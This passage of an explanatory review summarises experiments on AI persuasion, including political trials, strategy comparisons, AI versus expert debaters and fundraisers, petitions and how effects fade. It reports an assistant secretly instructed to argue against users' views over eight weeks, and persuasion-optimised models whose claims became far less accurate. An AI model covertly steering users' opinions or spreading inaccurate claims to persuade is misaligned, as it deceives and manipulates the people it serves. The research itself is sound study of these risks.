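The conversation and the message both had lasting effects, but the conversation's extra effect did not last. This matters for adaptive dialogue because responding to the listener is one of the main differences between a conversation and a message. Even the immediate advantage may be due to length, since seven turns give a model room for far more argument than 200 words do. A fairer comparison would use a fixed series of messages as long as the conversation.

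An earlier experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues compared a generic AI message, an AI message customised to the reader, and interactive exchanges with AI meant to make people think harder about the issue. All of them changed attitudes compared with a control group. Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that neither customised messages nor deep conversations seemed to work better than one basic argument.

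Argyle's result on customised messages fits the UK trial, but her result on conversation seems to contradict it. Sample size may explain part of the conflict. Based on the UK trial's precision, a study would need about 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups, and roughly 50,000 to detect the 0.43 points that personalisation added. A smaller experiment that finds no benefit from tailoring can't rule out one that small. The conversations may also have differed in how much information they contained.

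### Strategies that did worse than supplying information

All eight instructions told the model to persuade. The basic one specified no approach, six others each described a particular approach, and the last described all six and let the model choose which to use. The table compares each instruction with the basic one and gives the number of fact-checkable claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment.

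| Instruction | Effect, all experiments | Effect, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
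| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The free-choice instruction comes closest to testing an adaptive strategy. Models given this instruction did nearly a point worse than models that always supplied information. A model that could judge its listeners well should have done at least as well, because it could have supplied information whenever that was best. The models may have chosen badly, or they may have chosen well for a few listeners and used weaker strategies with the rest.

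Deep canvassing, which centers on drawing out the listener's views first, has changed attitudes when human canvassers used it. It did worst here, possibly because listening used up much of a nine-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results apply only to these strategies as models carried them out, and that people may find empathy from a machine less convincing.

The researchers conclude that claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, is a key reason some models and instructions persuade more than others. Across the eight instructions, claim density correlated with persuasion at 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change. The correlation estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99.

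Some results don't fit the rule that more claims persuade more. Models told to show that other people agreed made nearly three times as many claims as those with the basic instruction, yet persuaded slightly less. Adding claims also seems to have diminishing returns. In one round of conversations with GPT-4o, the instruction to supply information added 6.4 claims and 2.65 points. In the third experiment, which included stronger models, it added 17.5 claims but only 2.81 points. The reward model gained 2.32 points while adding 1.15 claims. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for only about a third of a point. Better-chosen claims, a better style or a better fit to the listener could explain the rest.

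The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to supply evidence probably also makes replies longer and more confident. A later experiment tested the role of volume more directly by slowing a model down.

These results also concern opinions, and the petition experiments ranked strategies differently for actions.

### Taking the facts away

Researchers can also test whether facts persuade by forbidding the model to use them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a set of election experiments published in *Nature* in December. Their models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

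The US conversations lasted about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. According to a news summary on the website Brewminate, the conversations moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. The shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about 10 points. In a smaller US experiment on legalising psychedelics, the shifts were roughly 10 to 14 points.

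The researchers also looked at which strategies the models used. Politeness, factual arguments and replies that addressed the particular person were all associated with more persuasion. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that "Simply observing 'the AI used X strategy' is correlational" and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random. The objection is strong because the listener influences what the model says. Someone who is open to changing their mind may ask for evidence, receive a lot of it and then move towards the model's position. The facts would correlate with the change even if that person would have moved without them.

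The condition that withheld facts partly addresses this objection. When the researchers told the model to argue without facts or evidence, it became much less persuasive. The listener's curiosity can't explain this drop, because the researchers changed the model's instructions rather than just observing what it did.

But a chatbot forbidden to use facts may also lose credibility, because answering "What's your evidence?" with generalities can make it seem evasive or incompetent. The condition shows that a model without evidence is a weak persuader, but not that a model with plenty of evidence would gain by adding more, or that the other strategies Lin and colleagues observed had any effect. The UK trial comes closer to what the referee wanted because it randomised eight strategies. The two studies support each other on the importance of facts, though they aren't entirely independent because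 Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In the UK trial, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims and score each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. To validate the method, they had two professional fact-checkers score 198 messages, and the pair's average scores correlated with the checker model's at 0.84. All of those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it's less certain how well the checker model handled claims by other models.

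Telling models to supply information made them more persuasive and less accurate. The table compares that instruction with the average of the other seven in the third experiment.

| Model | Attitude change: other → information | Claims: other → information | Accurate claims: other → information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
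| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

By these figures, a typical conversation with the newer GPT-4o went from about 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims to about 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate. The number of accurate claims more than doubled, while the number of inaccurate ones rose about fivefold.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, its share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so it barely followed the instruction and the test was weak. Comparing all the conditions in the trial gives better evidence. Among conditions with the same total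 number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive, and in some experiments they were less so. Grok-3 fits this pattern because it made the most claims and the least accurate ones but persuaded less than GPT-4.5.

The loss of accuracy also doesn't seem inevitable. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive. Using the reward model, which scored replies only on how persuasive they would be, lowered that share by 2.2 points. A developer could in principle reward accuracy as well, though this trial didn't measure how much less persuasive the model would then be.

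False claims still pose some danger even if they add nothing to persuasion. Someone who reads 28 claims in nine minutes can't check them all, and may go on believing the 11 false ones after the change in opinion has faded.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these trials agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics with a model. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a model that had to work its arguments into ordinary use.

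They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue, whenever the subject fitted naturally, against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other groups used the assistant without those instructions. At the end, one of these other groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

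| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for the policy, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The last row gives the most striking comparison, but the researchers calculated it after seeing the data. They counted anyone who supported a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" vote and everyone else as a "no". A small change in attitude can turn a "no" into a "yes", so the 21 points aren't comparable with the attitude changes of about ten points in the UK trial. The open conversation's 0.49 on a five-point scale, which spans four points, is equivalent to about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, close to the UK result. The covert effect of 1 percentage point has an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it might be zero, though the more sensitive measure in the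 first row suggests a small real effect.

One problem for the covert assistant was a lack of opportunity. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics partway through to create more openings. But this can't fully explain the small effect, because adjusting for the people it didn't reach raises the estimate to only 0.068 standard deviations.

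The arguments were also much shorter: the sentences that mentioned basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. In a separate test during the first month, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant while it quietly took a favourable view. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced assistant, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work reasonably well if the conversation is about the topic.

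Timing may exaggerate the gap, since people gave their views immediately after the open conversation, while many covert arguments were days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded at the rate seen in the UK trial, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is still four times the covert effect.

Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could instruct its assistant to argue harder, but Velez and colleagues point out that this would also make the persuasion easier to detect.

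### Whether deeper knowledge of a person would help more

Personalisation added only 0.43 points in the UK trial, and none of the methods added as much as 1 point. The effect may have been small because the models had little information about each person. In the first experiment, they received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In the other two, the training and the reward model could also use nine details, including age, education, party and how important the person thought the issue was. An assistant that has helped someone for a year might have information about their debts, family and worries.

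Whether tailoring would matter depends on how differently people respond to the same argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of listeners move 12 points after an economic argument and 8 after a moral one, and the other half do the reverse. Using either argument on everyone would move listeners 10 points on average. A model that always picked the more effective argument for each listener would average 12 points, and one that picked it 60% of the time would average 10.4.

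The 0.43 points could therefore mean that the models were bad at guessing which argument would suit whom, and better information might multiply the effect several times. Or people may respond so similarly that tailoring can add little. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their experiment can't distinguish it from the first.

There are other reasons to take the reply seriously. The models without personal information could still learn about people during the conversation, so the trial measured the benefit of having that information in advance, not the full benefit of tailoring. The poor result for drawing out the listener's views also suggests that listening left less time for arguing in a short chat. An assistant that had learned the same things over months could start arguing immediately. In the policy-choice games, o3 did better when it could see what the listener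 knew and wanted.

The written explanation was probably the most useful information for tailoring. Someone who says they oppose a policy because of its cost has told the model which objection to answer, and knowing their hobbies as well is unlikely to help as much. The gain from tailoring also stayed small when the researchers trained the reward model on personal details and people's actual changes of attitude, which should have picked up any strong pattern linking the two.

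The covert experiment used a more familiar assistant but gives the reply little support. Users could import a summary of themselves from their previous AI service, and by the end they had used the new assistant for three months. Views shifted slightly more among users who trusted it at the start than among those who didn't (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance. However, the assistant was instructed to mention basic income briefly, which is a weak form of persuasion. The experiment therefore didn't test the combination that the reply is about, a familiar assistant that builds an argument around what it knows about the user.

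A direct test would give everyone an open conversation of the same length with an assistant they had used for months. For some people, the assistant could use their own history to choose its arguments, and for others it would use arguments chosen for a different user with the same starting opinion. The study would need tens of thousands of long-term users to detect a gain as small as the one in the UK trial, but only about a thousand to detect a gain of 3 points.

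## AI against expert human persuaders, and what slowing it down showed

The political trials compared models with one another and with control conversations, so they don't show how a model would do against a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (later revised as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*), which reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. On average, the AI was more persuasive than laypeople, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Every conversation was typed, so neither side could see or hear the other.

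### The human persuaders

In the first three experiments, listeners rated one of ten UK policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Software paired each listener with a person or a model, and listeners weren't told which. The models were told to supply facts and evidence, the instruction that worked best in the large UK trial. The table gives attitude changes compared with a control conversation, in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

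| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The list of issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was about 12.9 points, so its lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over random laypeople.

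The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted to choose the ten policy positions they expected to argue best. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. As an incentive, the best persuader in every group except the random laypeople won £1,000.

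The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who initially disagreed with the position, perhaps partly because their views could shift further.

No individual debater clearly beat the AI either. The highest estimate for any debater was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. But a debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's skill precisely. The statistical model therefore pulls each estimate towards the group's average, so an exceptional debater would look more ordinary than they were.

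The chat rules may have widened the AI's lead. Nobody could copy and paste, which kept people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker could prepare paragraphs in advance and paste them in.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second experiment after two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and read what the AI would have said.

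The debaters then wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but they weren't detectably more persuasive. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 2.5. The AI's lead over them was 6.0 points in the first experiment and 4.1 in the second. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

The researchers also tested a version of the AI set to reply more briefly and slowly, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds. In the first experiment, debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words and started almost immediately.

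Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the word target every day:

new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point. The new target is then (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the final average down to 51.

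The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The full-speed AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one.

The slowed AI's messages were about 83% shorter, yet it kept roughly 70% of its persuasive effect (about 9.7 of 13.8 points). It no longer had a lead over the coached debaters.

The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. The shorter messages may have left out material that helped persuade listeners, or listeners may have lost interest during the minute-and-a-half wait. Testing long, slow messages and short, fast ones would separate these explanations.

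### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins by supplying more information. The full-speed AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Listeners' ratings changed in a way that fits this explanation:

| Rating of the partner | Change when the AI was slowed, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Strength of arguments | −11.8 |
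| How much the listener learned | −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| Seeming human | +7.5 |

Claim density also predicted how persuasive each group of human persuaders and each version of the AI was. It accounted for about 89% of the differences between these groups and versions when measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 20. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, there was no clear remaining difference between AI and people.

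As in the UK trial, the researchers didn't randomise the number of claims, so this relationship can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. It also rests on only 13 conditions, and those with more claims tended to have longer messages and faster replies.

One comparison in the study also suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they made about 4.6 per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they did something else that the AI didn't.

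Another challenge comes from the benchmark of seven commercial models. Chen and colleagues reused the information instruction from the UK trial, and it brought no overall gain in either of their two experiments. With GPT-5, a plain instruction to persuade raised support for the model's position by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 11.0 for the information instruction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the information instruction did slightly better (20.3 points against 17.4), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

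These conversations covered only immigration and the minimum wage, and listeners may already have heard the main facts about both. Still, the researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the poor result for GPT-5 is good evidence that telling a model to use more information doesn't always make it more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Heavier use of sources and numbers wasn't associated with more persuasion, but suggesting a concrete action was associated with much more. This is weaker evidence, because the persuading model may wait until a listener is starting to agree before it suggests an action such as calling a politician. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the persuading model made.

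### How much is left for rapport

The slowed AI persuaded less even though it seemed more human, which is some evidence against the common view that people persuade mainly through rapport. But listeners also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, so the test reduced rapport along with information. Some listeners may feel understood because they get a full answer to their objection.

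Appearing human seems to matter little in this kind of conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the same chatbot introduced itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.06.

These results come from short political conversations between strangers, in which a listener can judge an argument without trusting the speaker. Rapport may matter more when a caller asks for a password, because the listener then has to judge the caller. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that the AI's lead may not extend to human persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts.

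The AI's lead might also shrink in speech, because people speak faster than they type, while a model takes longer to deliver speech than text. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking, while one of the AI's 294-word replies would take about two minutes to say aloud. A face or a camera might help either side, but these experiments included neither, and in political messages from people, video has been only slightly more persuasive than text.

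### Donations

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. People talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The model's instructions were to explain what individual donations achieve.

According to the revised paper, the AI raised 14.7 points more of the bonus than the canvassers, or about 15p more per listener. The first version put the lead at 10.8 points, with the AI 17.2 points above the control group and the canvassers 6.4. Based on those figures, it described AI as "nearly 3x more effective", but that ratio is very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8.

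People gave up real money, but only a small amount they had just received. Canvassers who normally talk to donors had to type instead.

Listeners also rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging a donation, such as stirring emotion or helping them plan how to give. The AI scored higher on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one. It may have used the others unprompted, or people who liked the conversation may have given it high marks for everything, so we can't learn much from the ratings about why the AI raised more.

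### Petitions, and why attitudes are a poor guide to action

The petition experiments come from an overlapping team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and several universities. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. Talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

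In the first experiment, the instruction to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions. Yet the two raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points respectively. Attitudes changed more in conditions where people said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87), but reported learning had no clear relationship with signing (−0.15).

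A likely reason is that the changes in attitude and the extra signatures came mostly from different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who did. Supporters don't need more facts about child poverty, but they may need a push to sign.

The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to act:

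| Strategy | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Build up from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give information about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four fell between 16.2 and 23.7. Free choice, the most adaptive of these strategies, came first here, whereas in the UK trial it was less effective than supplying information. But its lead over the next best strategy was only 2.5 points, with a margin of error of around 4. The model may also have used more techniques when it could choose freely, whether or not it fitted them to the listener.

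The effect was much smaller when the action took effort. In the first experiment, people could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking a button up to 100 times. Those who had talked to a persuasive model made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and this difference was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

### How long the effects lasted

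When listeners from the expert experiments were surveyed again in September 2026, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. A median of ten months had passed since the first two experiments and five since the third. Listeners from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

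The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but its main result is plausible because the effects of AI conversations had also faded in earlier studies. In the UK trial, about a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the first experiment of the 2025 framework paper, a chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale over five weeks, so 57% remained. A three-minute video of a teacher explaining his support for the same policy kept 56% of its effect.

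Persuasion by people therefore seems to fade in much the same way as persuasion by AI. The experiments with expert persuaders also found substantial decay for both. Fading matters less if someone has to act only once, since a signature or payment still counts after the effect fades. It also matters less if the AI can talk to the person again, but these experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

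### Why a meta-analysis found no AI advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (December 2025) seems to contradict the expert experiments. It combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, involving 17,422 people, and found almost no difference on average. Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (with a small correction for sample size), was 0.02, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.09.

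If the standard deviation of attitudes is about 30 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the top of that interval is less than 3 points. The AI led every group in the table of human persuaders by more than that.

The age of the evidence explains much of the conflict. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message, so the model could not answer objections or add material.

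Results in the meta-analysis also varied much more than chance would explain, so there are real differences between studies that the average doesn't show. In an analysis of several features together, conversations favoured AI more than single messages did. But that analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results, so the pattern is unreliable.

Nearly half of the participants came from the two experiments in the 2025 framework paper, which compared chatbots with videos of people making the case, including real campaign advertisements. The chatbots were no more persuasive than the videos. The chatbots had instructions to listen actively, build rapport and keep the language simple. In a typical conversation they wrote only 258 to 281 words over five turns, or 50 to 60 words per turn, about the same as the slowed AI that tied with the coached debaters.

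The later benchmark used a similar set-up with newer models, which wrote about 88 words per turn. These models were more persuasive than the advertisements. On immigration, they raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. Both the models and the length of their messages had changed, so this isn't a clean test of length. But the pattern is consistent with AI persuading about as well as people when it writes briefly and better when it writes more.

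### Whether this would happen outside paid studies

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a conversation. Outside a study, a persuader has to get someone to listen before trying to change their mind. The 2025 framework paper calls these steps receiving a message and accepting it, and most experiments measure only acceptance.

To measure the first step, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a bot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change of mind, the cost is $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people to take part lowered this to between $48 and $53. The researchers estimated $100 for ordinary video advertising.

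That comparison is very generous to the chatbot because the researchers assumed that an advertisement would have only 1% of its survey effect in real life, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from a panel of 12 experts, and the panel's median estimate was 14%. Using the median would cut the cost of advertising from $100 to about $7 per persuaded voter.

Reach is also a problem. When the advertisement offered $1 for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it went on to write at least two messages in a conversation. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed votes.

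A company that already runs a popular assistant wouldn't need to advertise, but it would have to wait for users to raise a suitable topic. In the eight-week covert experiment, Velez and colleagues found that economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. They also cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. People who do raise politics are probably more engaged than average and harder to persuade.

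More chances to persuade didn't seem to help the covert assistant. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most chances later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no further. Arguing openly might put users off. When the researchers reran the first messages from the covert conversations with the instructions to argue openly, the covert replies did better with an automated judge of what users like.

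In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future. He worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

There are also reasons to expect larger effects than the covert experiment found. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, while a company could train a model to persuade. Their users also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more wary. Even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election.

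Getting people to listen may also be easier when a campaign wants them to act than when it wants to change their opinions. A campaign seeking signatures or donations can start with its own supporters, who are more likely to talk to its chatbot than the opponents it would need to reach to change opinions. Supporters also produced most of the extra signatures in the petition experiments.
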